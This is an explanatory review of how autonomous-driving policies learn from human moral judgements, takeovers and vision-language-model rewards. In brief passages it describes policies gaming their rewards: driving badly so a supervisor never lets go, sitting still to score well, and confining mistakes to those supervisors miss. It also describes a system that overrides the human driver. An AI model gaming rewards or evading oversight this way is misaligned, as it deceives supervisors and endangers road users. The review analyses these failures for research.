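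The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. Compared with the "Western" cluster, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the "Southern" cluster, which is made up largely of Latin American countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Differences between individuals were smaller, and splitting the respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

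The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample, and they knew exactly who would die, which a car could not know. A more damaging criticism is that they had no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom a car should save, and 87.7 per cent chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

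Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray used a less flattering wording for equal treatment, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still favoured the young. Their choices between crashes had favoured people of higher social status, but on the slider for status they favoured equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor set it.

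"Equal" is also an imprecise instruction. Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand it in different ways, and proposed impartiality as the better concept. For example, ignoring everyone's age and drawing lots between the victims both treat people equally in some sense, but they need different software.

This dispute matters for training because each comparison forces a choice, so a rater who thinks status should be irrelevant cannot express that in a single answer. If unconscious bias tilts a panel's answers to 55–45 in favour of the executive over the homeless person, a reward model will learn a small score gap of 0.2, and a policy that maximises reward will favour the executive every time. The panel would then have trained a car to discriminate in a way its members reject. Developers can reduce this danger by letting raters mark a difference as irrelevant, or by leaving status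 out of the reward model's inputs.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an agent directly on moral judgements about unavoidable collisions. They designed it to take over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

Mbrice and colleagues used 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The scenarios follow a codebook, a set of written rules for constructing dilemmas and determining the correct answers. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passenger count and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The codebook's utilitarian answer is the action that harms the fewest pedestrians. That action is swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and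 swerving right in 40.

Two raters from a college population, neither with formal training in these ethical theories, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Mbrice and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the answers and trained the agent with PPO to maximise

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

where R_base covers basic safety constraints and R_learned is the reward model's score. For comparison they trained a second agent without any human preferences, using only the reward built into the environment. They call this direct supervision.

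Mbrice and colleagues also tried a "Kantian" version, in which the correct answer is always to stay on course. The agent learned this, but a program that ignored its inputs would too, so the researchers treat the result as a check on their software, not as evidence of moral learning.

| Agent or rule | Match with the utilitarian answers | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve left | 50% | All 200 scenarios |
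| Trained with human preferences | 42.5% | The 40 test scenarios |
| Direct supervision, at its peak | 90.3% | A training curve |

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low score to the raters, who they say rewarded inaction or self-sacrifice over redirecting harm towards fewer people. In their view, the agent faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". They connect this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction.

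### What the agent probably learned

The agent trained on human preferences matched 17 of the 40 test answers. With so few scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 58 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent that a car would score by always swerving left.

The agent's errors followed a pattern, however. It did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios. If the test set has the same mix of answers as the whole, 20 of its scenarios call for swerving left, and the agent got all of them wrong. In that case, it matched 17 of the other 20, at least five of them by swerving right. Omission bias alone should have discouraged swerving in both directions. The pattern looks more like a failure to learn to swerve left, which can happen in reinforcement learning if a policy stops trying an action early in training.

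The claim about self-sacrifice is also problematic because the utilitarian answers count only pedestrians, so sacrificing passengers to spare more pedestrians matches the codebook. Mbrice and colleagues report self-sacrifice in about half of the scenarios but do not say which of the three actions counts as self-sacrifice.

Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, and that its scores rose or held steady while true performance declined. They had already tried to reduce overfitting by updating the model every 50 rounds of training instead of every 10. If the reward model learned noise, the agent did not faithfully learn the raters' ethics. They could check this directly by counting how often the two raters' choices agreed with the codebook, and by measuring how well the reward model predicted answers it had not seen. They report neither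 figure, nor the number of comparisons.

The weight of 0.7 doesn't show how much the raters influenced the agent either, because the paper gives no range for the base term. The learned score could range from −3 to 3 before weighting, so after weighting it could favour one action over another by at most 4.2 points.

The 90.3 per cent and 42.5 per cent figures are not directly comparable. No whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives 90.3 per cent, so that figure may be an average over repeated training decisions. It is also the highest point on a curve. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that adding the preference model caused most of the difference, though the fault may lie in the software rather than the raters' moral judgements.

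Evidence from larger groups also suggests that people don't generally dislike redirecting harm. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people drove a virtual car through dilemmas, some of which involved sacrificing themselves. They mostly spared the greatest number. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving more lives and only weakly preferred inaction. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding concerns two people's preferences.

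The agent made one decision for each list of numbers and never drove. The paper's picture of the CARLA simulator is only an illustration.

An easy follow-up would be to swap left and right in every scenario and train again. If the agent still refuses to swerve left, the problem lies in the training, but if it now refuses to swerve right, the cause is in the scenarios or the answers. Showing the same comparisons to 100 people would then test whether the two raters were unusual.

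### Measuring omission bias

A developer can test for omission bias directly by fitting a simple reward to the comparisons:

R = −a × deaths − b × (1 if the car swerves, 0 if it stays on course)

Suppose raters split evenly between staying on course, which kills two people, and swerving, which kills one. The two scores must then be equal, so −2a = −a − b, and b equals a. These raters judge the act of swerving to be as bad as one more death.

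Once the penalty b is a separate number, the developer can keep it or set it to zero. That is a moral decision and not just the removal of an error, because many people sincerely believe that killing is worse than letting die. A neural reward model can contain the same penalty, but it is hard to find there.

### Three dilemmas for connected cars

Gao, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Alignment Decision Making for Connected Autonomous Vehicle in Traffic Dilemmas*, used human feedback in a more complex network for cars that exchange data with other vehicles. The network combines sensor readings with data from other vehicles and adjusts its internal features using an "ethical alignment factor" derived from the feedback. They tested it on three traffic dilemmas in simulation, and also with physical equipment connected to the simulation (hardware in the loop).

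Gao and colleagues report that decisions moved closer to human preferences and that the average percentage of "ethical bias weights" fell by 45.06 per cent after 150 training episodes. Their abstract does not give the number or identity of the people who provided feedback. The percentage is also hard to interpret as evidence about ethics, because a change in a network's weights doesn't show that people approve of the resulting decisions. A blind comparison by new raters, like the one for TrajHF, would be better evidence.

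### What training does with disagreement

Suppose 70 per cent of raters want the car to stay on course in some dilemma and 30 per cent want it to swerve. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

A policy that maximises the score stays on course every time, and it would do the same if the split were 51–49. The penalty for departing from the starting policy can keep some randomness in its choices. With a penalty weight β of 1 and a starting policy that chose each action half the time, the trained policy reproduces the 70–30 split. But developers often remove this randomness when they test or deploy a policy. Mbrice and colleagues' agent, for example, always takes its most probable action at test time.

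Thapa, Griffith and Rathore show in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* how a majority preference can become a fixed rule. They took Moral Machine choices between saving one person and saving a larger group, and used a Bradley–Terry model to convert them into weights for two moral theories. Utilitarianism counted the deaths, while deontology penalised only the act of redirecting the danger. A reinforcement-learning agent then used these weights in a trolley problem on a grid. Under one of the voting methods they tested, the agent always redirected the trolley when the larger group had more than one member, even though some Moral Machine participants had chosen otherwise.

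One argument for following the majority is that when people split 70–30, it gives 70 per cent of them the decision they wanted, whereas choosing at random in that ratio would on average give only 58 per cent what they wanted. But it becomes a problem when the same people lose every time, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. If a different 30 per cent are outvoted in each of ten dilemmas, everyone gets their way in about seven, but if it is always the same 30 per cent, perhaps people who walk or cycle everywhere, they never get their way.

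Even a majority may not exist when there are three actions. Suppose three raters rank them as follows:

- Stay, left, right
- Left, right, stay
- Right, stay, left

Two of the three prefer staying to swerving left, two prefer swerving left to swerving right, and two prefer swerving right to staying. Each action wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three actions the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. What the car does then depends on the base reward or chance.

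### Larger panels and better questions

If only two people rate a comparison, they can only agree or tie, so their answers can't show whether the population splits 70–30 or 95–5 on it. A random panel of 100 people would measure a 70 per cent share to within about nine percentage points. A larger sample doesn't correct for skew, as the Moral Machine illustrates. Developers should also check that people who answer more questions don't have more influence on the results.

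Clearer questions would help separate mistakes from moral disagreement. The question of which manoeuvre hurts fewer people has a factual answer, and a rater who gets it wrong needs a better display. Deciding which manoeuvre is more ethically appropriate also requires a judgement about whose injuries matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study of driving comparisons in which participants had to state their confidence and give a reason for every choice. The researchers also avoided labels such as "first" and "left", in case these influenced the answers. A developer could use the recorded reasons to distinguish a rater who thinks swerving is wrong from one who thought there would be no collision.

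Another remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group and choose the action whose lowest group score is highest. Suppose 70 per cent of people belong to one group and the rest to another. Staying on course scores 1 with the larger group and 0 with the smaller, swerving left scores 0 with the larger and 1 with the smaller, and swerving right scores 0.6 with both. Staying on course has the highest weighted average, 0.7, but under this method the car would swerve right, because that action's lowest score is 0.6 and the lowest score for each of the others is 0.

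This protects a consistent minority, but the scores may not be comparable between groups. In a Bradley–Terry model, a group that answers more consistently gets larger score gaps, whether or not its members care more. Someone must also choose the groups. The Moral Machine suggests that dividing people by country would matter more than dividing them by age or income, but it can't determine whether a visitor's car should follow the preferences of the country it is in.

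Deliberation is slower. A panel hears evidence, including from people who would bear the risk, discusses the options and votes on a general rule. The extra time seems worthwhile here because people's answers depend so much on the question. Someone may say in a survey that a car should sacrifice its passenger, then refuse to buy one that would, without having had to reconcile the two views. Deliberation would not remove all disagreement, and an organiser can still bias the result by choosing which evidence the panel hears.

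### Writing the rule instead

Such a panel would produce a written rule, which developers could program without training on any rater's choices. If developers already know the rule, learning it from comparisons only adds errors, as Mbrice and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Their inputs already include the number of pedestrians in each of three directions. A program that chose the direction with the fewest pedestrians would match the utilitarian answer in every scenario, except perhaps for ties, while their best trained agent peaked at 90.3 per cent.

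A written rule can also respect limits that a majority would ignore, such as the German ethics code's ban on distinguishing between victims by age. A reward model trained on people's answers to the Moral Machine would learn to make that distinction.

The main argument for using raters is that moral intuitions depend on details that no short rule covers. This argument is good for everyday driving but weaker for unavoidable crashes, because the details that matter there are the ones a car is least likely to identify in the last half-second, and there will be few real cases that could reveal a mistake.

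A better reason for consulting the public, given by Awad and colleagues, is that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find offensive. Surveys can help identify such rules without being used as training data. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach by expressing public preferences as an explicit formula.

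When Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road, 89.9 per cent picked the one whose choices depended on the number of victims and whether it had to swerve, but not on the victims' age, gender or status. A developer can follow this preference by withholding age, gender and status from the part of the software that chooses between victims. The rest of the system still needs to recognise children so that the car can slow down near them.

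## Learning from a person who takes over the controls

A supervisor can teach a car to slow down near children by taking the controls when it approaches a school gate too fast, braking, and handing back control once satisfied. Several research groups train policies directly on such takeovers, mostly in simulators and sometimes with no reward function.

### What a takeover shows and leaves out

A takeover shows that the policy's action was unacceptable in that state, that the person's action was better, and that something in the preceding seconds led to that state. It also provides the person's exact steering and braking, which a comparison or rating does not.

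A takeover doesn't show why the person stepped in. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, asked participants to intervene if they saw danger, a broken traffic rule, or anything they wouldn't have done themselves. Braking for a child and braking for an uncomfortably fast bend look much the same in the data. If a supervisor drops back behind a cyclist on a narrow, wet road, one takeover doesn't show whether they did it because of the cyclist, the width or the rain. It also doesn't show how serious the fault was, or whether the person's response was the best one available.

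These methods also learn from the moments when the supervisor doesn't intervene, which Peng and colleagues treat as evidence that the policy's driving matches the supervisor's preferences. That is reasonable if the supervisor is attentive, but someone watching an oncoming van may not notice how close the car is to the bicycle beside it.

### Proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues' method, proxy value propagation (PVP), turns takeovers into values. It keeps the value network of ordinary reinforcement learning, Q(s, a), which scores action a in state s, but trains it without a reward:

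1. The policy drives while a person watches, and the program stores each state, action and next state.
2. When the person holds down a button and drives, the program records both the person's action, a_h, and the action the policy would have taken, a_p. Only the person's action moves the car.
3. Training pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1, by minimising (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_p) + 1)².
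4. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to other states by minimising (Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))², where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers every action a′ available there.
5. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values, and the cycle repeats while the person keeps supervising.

Step 4 can't use a reward of −1 for each rejected action, because it needs the state that follows the action, and a rejected action never moved the car. If the only reward is +1 for each of the person's actions, the best strategy is to drive badly so that the person never lets go. Peng and colleagues found that a policy trained this way learned nothing useful. With γ at 0.99, the discounted rewards from an endless takeover add up to 100, whereas PVP's target value stays at 1 however long the takeover lasts.

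Suppose the supervisor takes over as the car closes in on a cyclist. The person's action has a value of 1, so step 4 pulls the value of the car's previous action towards 0.99, and the value of its action five seconds earlier towards about 0.6. These values are positive even though the car's approach caused the problem, because the formula uses the value of the best action still available, and the person found a good one. In practice, for steering and braking, the policy's own choice stands in for the best action. Earlier actions therefore get low values while the policy would still make the mistake, and high values once it has learned the correction. PVP is better suited to teaching a car how to get out of a bad position than how to avoid one. Ren and colleagues' method for production cars deals with the approach more directly, by replacing some of the training targets for the period before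 each takeover.

Five students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised the training. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, PVP reached a return of 350 in 37,000 steps, or about an hour. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the simulator's reward, had not reached that return after 300,000 steps.

In a longer comparison, people using a keyboard drove for 14,600 of 40,000 training steps, or about 24 minutes. The finished PVP policy reached its destination on 86 per cent of trips on unfamiliar roads, compared with 97 per cent for human drivers. SAC, another standard algorithm, reached 82 per cent after a million steps, though with a higher average return. Supervision made training much safer, with about 77 collisions compared with 2,760 for SAC. But the finished PVP policy averaged 0.90 collisions per test trip, compared with 0.73 for SAC and 0.47 for TD3,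 so takeovers evidently taught it less about avoiding collisions than the other policies learned by having them.

Without step 4, which spreads the values, the success rate fell from 86 to 22 per cent. Peng and colleagues also draw half of each training batch from takeovers, even when takeovers become rare. When they didn't, the policy sometimes lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, because each demonstration of this lasts only a moment.

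### Applying one correction to the next few moments

A good supervisor steps in early, so the car never reaches the most dangerous states and the recordings contain no corrections for them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces PPL, a method that addresses this problem by predicting where the car will go over the next second if it keeps repeating its current action. PPL also draws the predicted path on the supervisor's screen.

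If the supervisor takes over, PPL assumes that the same correction would also be better than the rejected action in each of the next four predicted states, which cover 0.4 seconds. Each step of a takeover therefore yields five comparisons instead of one. For each of these states, s̃, training minimises

−ln of 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [ln π(a_h | s̃) − ln π(a_p | s̃)]))

with β set to 0.1. This is the DPO loss without the starting policy. A second term imitates what the person did in the states the car actually reached. PPL needs no value network.

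Nobody judged the four predicted states, so their labels are guesses based on a human action. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and the supervisor steers left, steering left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later. Two seconds later, it might take the car into oncoming traffic. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the person's performance and the policy's grows no faster than

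√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how wrong the guessed labels are, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the data differ from those the policy visits. Looking further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the paper's tests, the success rate rose as the horizon grew from two steps to four, then levelled off and eventually fell at longer horizons.

With people supervising, PPL reached a 76 per cent success rate in 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46 per cent in the same number of steps, with the person driving for 4,900. Cai and colleagues argue that showing the predicted path also reduces mental effort. This is plausible, but they measured how much people drove, not how tired they became.

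The forecast can come from a simple model of the car's motion that assumes everyone else stands still. In tests with a trained network as the supervisor, using this model lowered the success rate only from 81 to 78 per cent. On a real street, the model would fail to predict a cyclist's swerve.

### Letting the policy ask for help

PVP and PPL both need somebody to watch the whole time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) lets the policy request help instead. After two supervised trips, the method, AIM, trains a network to estimate how likely the expert is to object to an action. The expert's actions get a label of −1, and policy actions that differ markedly from them get +1. The car hands over control when the estimate is higher than 95 per cent of the estimates for its recorded driving. It takes control back when its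 chosen action is close enough to the expert's.

Older methods request help when several copies of the policy disagree. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, this approach failed to request help when the vehicle in front turned suddenly, and later requested it on a bend that the policy could already handle. AIM's estimates change as the policy improves, so they matched the expert's decisions better.

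AIM reached an 82 per cent success rate with 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, compared with 62 per cent for PVP. PVP requires the expert to watch throughout, so every step counts towards the 2,000, even though the expert drove for only about 400 of them. Under AIM, the expert spent less time watching without driving, but drove for about 1,900 steps, nearly five times as many.

The expert in this experiment was a trained network, and no people took part. The network can respond to a request instantly, but a person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the scene, and a two-second delay is 20 steps in this simulator. On a road, AIM would also remove the one person who could catch a danger that the policy failed to flag.

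### Networks standing in for people

Researchers use networks in place of human supervisors because people are expensive and their results vary, while a network can supervise the same experiment many times. This makes methods easier to compare, but a method may need a different amount of help from a person than from a network.

| Method | Supervisor | Total steps | Steps the supervisor drove | Success rate |
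|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, original study | People | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |
| PVP, PPL study | People | 10,000 | 4,900 | 46% |
| PPL | People | 10,000 | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP, PPL study | Network | 10,000 | 2,500 | 56% |
| PPL | Network | 6,000 | 1,200 | 80% |
| PVP, AIM study | Network | 2,000 | 400 | 62% |
| AIM | Network | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |

The PVP result in the AIM study isn't comparable with the others because Cai and colleagues trained every policy in that study by plain imitation. They did this to isolate the effect of when the expert stepped in.

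The PPL study used both people and a network as supervisors. The people drove better, completing 95 per cent of trips on their own, against 83 per cent for the network. Yet all seven interactive methods in the study produced better policies with the network, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and needed less driving from it than from people. PVP needed about half as much. This is probably because the network was more consistent. It took over without delay whenever the forecast showed a collision, a departure from the road or very slow progress, and it applied the same rule every time. A method that has worked only with a network supervisor probably needs considerably more help from people than its published figure suggests.

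Replacing the person with a stand-in also changes what the policy learns. Cai and colleagues trained their stand-in for 20 million steps on programmed measures of progress and safety. A policy that learns from the stand-in's takeovers picks up the priorities set by those measures, and no person has judged any of its driving.

### Tired, late and inconsistent supervisors

Peng and colleagues limited each session to an hour and made participants rest for at least three hours afterwards. They also removed random variation from the policy's actions, because people found it exhausting to correct a car that kept jerking. When they restored the variation in tests with the CARLA simulator, the success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent.

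When a supervisor reacts late, bad driving enters the data as good driving. At 8 metres per second, a one-second delay lets the car travel eight metres while too close to a cyclist. PVP does not correct for the delay, so it stores the ten steps from that second as acceptable.

Supervisors can also disagree. If one demonstrates a pass with a gap of 1.2 metres and another rejects the same pass, the labels +1 and −1 average to zero, and the policy learns nothing about whether the gap is wide enough. Plain imitation can do worse, because if one supervisor steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the action that minimises the squared error is to drive straight at the obstacle.

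An over-cautious supervisor who takes over whenever a bicycle appears gives safe passes a value of −1, and the policy may learn never to pass. The control device also matters. People using a gamepad tended to push the stick to its limits, and HACO, an older method with no bound on its values, then completed none of its test trips, compared with 36 per cent when people used a steering wheel.

Peng and colleagues give a formula for how much such errors matter during training. The expected number of unwanted actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

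(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps in which the policy does something unwanted and the person does not take over, ε is the chance that the person's own action is unwanted, and ψ is the share of steps that the person drives. If κ is 0.1 per cent, ε is 1 per cent, ψ is 37 per cent and γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.47. If ψ falls to 5 per cent as the policy improves, the limit drops to 0.15, and missed takeovers account for two-thirds of it. The person's attention therefore matters more as takeovers become rarer and the job becomes duller. The formula covers only supervised driving, so it gives no limit for the finished policy driving alone.

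### Discounting or overriding the person

Hug-DRL, which Jingda Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, manages how control passes between a person and the policy. It detects when the person intervenes and labels each action as the person's or the policy's, so that it can train on them differently. Unlike PVP, Hug-DRL keeps an ordinary reward. During a takeover, training also pulls the policy towards the person's action, but less strongly if that action has little estimated advantage over the policy's own. This pull fades as training goes on. Wu and colleagues tested the system with 40 people and concluded that supervisors didn't need particular expertise.

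Huang and colleagues object that this kind of weighting doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance. Their system, PE-RLHF, can override the person. When a person takes over, the system also calculates what a conventional driving model would do. One part of the model sets the car's speed based on the gap to the vehicle ahead, and another decides when to change lanes. A group of value networks then scores the person's action and the model's. The car follows the person only if the person's action scores higher by at least a small margin. Otherwise, it follows the model. In one illustration, a person steers around a roadblock and then drifts towards the edge of the road, and the model takes over.

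They state a theorem that the combined driving earns as much expected reward as the better of the person and the model, and so never less than the model alone. This depends on several assumptions:

- The value networks rank the two actions correctly, even in states unlike those in their training data.
- Switching between the two from step to step does no harm. A car that begins the person's swerve and finishes with the model's braking could do worse than either alone.
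- Expected reward is a good measure of safety.
- The finished policy closely matches the combined driving that it learned from.

The model also acts only during a takeover. If the supervisor has fallen asleep, the car follows the untrained policy and the guarantee doesn't help.

Huang and colleagues call the method reward-free, but their formula for training the value networks includes a reward. If that reward favours speed, the system may override a person who is waiting patiently behind a cyclist. Huang and colleagues report better safety in MetaDrive than earlier methods, including when the quality of supervision varied. They had too few human supervisors to run the sensitivity tests more than once.

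### From simulators to real robots

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) used takeovers to train two real robots from scratch, a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot, rather than transferring a policy trained in simulation. Its method adds a term to PVP that trains the policy to imitate the person's actions directly. Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, with about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes.

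The delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using only colour and depth images. Peng and colleagues compared its policy with one that imitated about 2,000 steps of human driving, and ran 20 trials of each task.

| Task | Takeovers | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a person walking nearby | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears, then continue | 100% | 60% |

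In a second task, the robots followed a person across an empty car park. In all 20 trials, the four-legged robot kept up with a sharp turn that nobody had shown it during training, while the imitation policy failed every time. The supervisor had corrected the robot when it was about to lose sight of the person, a situation that ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

These results show that takeovers can teach useful behaviour despite noisy cameras and delays in remote control, but they provide little evidence about cars. Twenty successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The robots moved slowly enough for a supervisor to prevent most accidents, whereas a car at 30 miles per hour covers more than 13 metres in the second it may take someone to react.

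### Duties to people outside the car

Takeovers can teach a policy its duty to cyclists if the supervisor acts on that duty. A supervisor who takes over whenever the car comes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist gives close passes low values and wide passes high values, and with enough varied examples the policy should learn to leave room. The supervisor doesn't have to put the duty into words or choose a weight for it.

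However, the person who can take over is usually inside the car or watching the scene from its position. A pass that frightens a cyclist may feel uneventful from the driver's seat, and the cyclist can't intervene. PVP and PE-RLHF both aim to reduce takeovers, and PE-RLHF adds an explicit penalty for causing them. A policy can lower that penalty by driving better or by limiting its mistakes to those that supervisors tend to miss.

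PVP also gives every rejected action the same −1. Driving past a stopped school bus counts no more than hesitating at a green light, and a policy will probably learn more about whichever happens more often. The conventional model in PE-RLHF is more explicit about other people, but only some of them. When it considers a lane change, it adds up

the car's own gain in acceleration + p × the gains to the drivers behind

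and changes lanes if the total exceeds a threshold. The "politeness factor", p, sets how much the drivers behind count, while the formula has no term for a cyclist or pedestrian.

The experiments so far offer little evidence about whether the trained policies are considerate of others. The MetaDrive scenes contained other vehicles, traffic cones and broken-down cars, but their success rates would not show whether a car passed another inconsiderately. The robots did meet people on foot, but in the corridor Peng and colleagues recorded whether a robot hit someone or got stuck, not how close it came. In the car park, a robot failed if it came within a metre of the person it was following, but this rule did not cover passers-by.

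A developer could record why supervisors take over by asking them to press one of four buttons after each takeover: danger to the occupants, danger to others, a broken rule or discomfort. Cyclists could also review recordings and mark the moments when a supervisor should have taken over. To test whether the policy has learned to leave cyclists enough room, the developer could ask supervisors to enforce a gap of 1.5 metres when passing them on one set of roads, then measure the gaps the trained policy leaves on another.

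## Using language and vision-language models as judges

People who supervise a car can miss a close pass, and nobody can review every moment of a long training run. A simulator run often lasts a million steps, so a person who took two seconds to judge each step would need about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. Developers therefore give some of the judging to models trained on text and images from the web. A vision-language model can score camera images during training. A language model can turn people's reactions into preferences, or it can write the reward function and leave people to choose among the resulting policies.

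### Matching images to descriptions

Most image scoring relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and another part does the same for a piece of text. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (image · text) / (length of image × length of text)

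*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the usual reward as the similarity between the current image and a description of the goal. For example, if the image is represented by the vector (3, 4) and the text by (4, 3), their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

A description such as "drive safely" doesn't correspond to any particular image, however. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, therefore use two concrete descriptions, one of a clear road with no accidents and one of two cars that have collided. Their score is

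S = 0.5 × similarity to the clear road − 0.5 × similarity to the collision

They clip S to the range −0.03 to 0, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by the car's maximum speed gives a target speed. The example below uses invented similarities and a maximum of 30 km/h.

| Scene | Similarity to clear road | Similarity to collision | S | Rescaled | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
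| Open road | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.005 | 0.83 | 25 km/h |
| Close behind a stopped car | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.020 | 0.33 | 10 km/h |
| Crash | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.060 | 0 | 0 km/h |

The car earns more the closer it is to the target speed:

speed factor = 1 − |speed − target speed| / maximum speed

At 25 km/h the factor is 1 on the open road but only 0.5 behind the stopped car. The reward multiplies this factor by three others, which measure how well the car keeps to the lane centre, points along the road and avoids weaving. A car that moves out to give a cyclist room therefore loses reward, as it did under many hand-written rewards.

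### How well VLM-RL drove

Huang's team trained policies in one CARLA town with 20 other cars, then tested them on ten fixed routes in the same town. They repeated the training three times and tested the best version of the policy from each run. Their comparisons included ChatScene, whose reward is a weighted sum written by experts, and LORD, which gives more reward the less an image resembles a collision. They also trained a policy on the best published reward from REvolve, a system in which a language model writes the reward code.

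| Reward | Average speed | Successful trips | Average collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 19.3 km/h | 93% | 0.02 km/h |
| REvolve | 18.4 km/h | 83% | 1.53 km/h |
| ChatScene | 17.7 km/h | 73% | 1.18 km/h |
| LORD plus a speed term | 18.9 km/h | 67% | 2.80 km/h |
| LORD alone | 0.17 km/h | 0% | 0.02 km/h |

If each policy drove each route once, VLM-RL and REvolve differed by three trips out of 30. The large difference in collision speed is better evidence for VLM-RL. In four other towns, VLM-RL completed 70 to 100 per cent of trips.

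The VLM-RL paper's headline results are 10.5 per cent fewer collisions than REvolve and 104.6 per cent more completed routes than LORD plus a speed term. Both figures match the final training results. Using the stronger baseline for each comparison is fair, but 68 per cent of VLM-RL's training episodes still included a collision.

LORD's policy hardly moved, and neither did policies trained on three other rewards based only on image similarity. A stationary car can keep scoring well under these rewards because it looks nothing like a collision. VLM-RL solves this with a target speed, so the car loses reward if it sits still on an open road. Using both descriptions also helped, as the success rate fell to between 75 and 77 per cent with only one of them.

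These comparisons don't show how much CLIP contributed beyond the rest of the formula. A developer could test this by keeping the formula but setting the target speed from the measured distance to the car ahead. If that worked as well, CLIP would be using more computation than necessary to estimate that distance.

The tests also say nothing about vulnerable road users. Huang and colleagues leave interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights to future work.

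### Scoring recorded scenes and rewriting the descriptions

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to score recorded driving before policy training begins. The model receives the front-camera image and the car's speed, and returns written reasoning and a safety score, α, from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal). A second network learns to predict what happens next and how safe it will be, so the policy can train in imagined scenes without further calls to the vision-language model.

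The score controls how far the policy may depart from the recorded driving in pursuit of reward. In simplified form,

new probability of an action is proportional to recorded probability × exp(α × advantage)

Suppose the recorded drivers passed a cyclist as often as they waited, and passing has an advantage of 1. The policy passes 73 per cent of the time when α is 1, but only 55 per cent when α is 0.2. A separate cost term is needed to discourage dangerous actions because α depends on the situation, not the action. Without that term, the policy would copy the recorded drivers wherever α is 0, even if they squeezed past the cyclist.

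Qu and colleagues give the example of a stopped school bus with children crossing, where the danger is obvious from the scene before any collision is close. They report that their method was safer in simulation than the methods they compared it with, including when traffic density changed.

One pair of descriptions can't suit every street, so *DriveMind* (2025) generates new ones for unfamiliar scenes. It keeps a fixed encoder like CLIP but adds a detector for these scenes. When the detector is triggered, a second vision-language model describes the current scene and an ideal one, and the reward uses both descriptions. That model was trained on examples written by GPT-4, so those examples influence which driving is rewarded. If the second model describes an ideal street as one where traffic flows freely, the policy may learn to hurry past a cyclist. A developer would need to read a sample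 of the descriptions as well as the scores.

### Interpreting a driver's reactions

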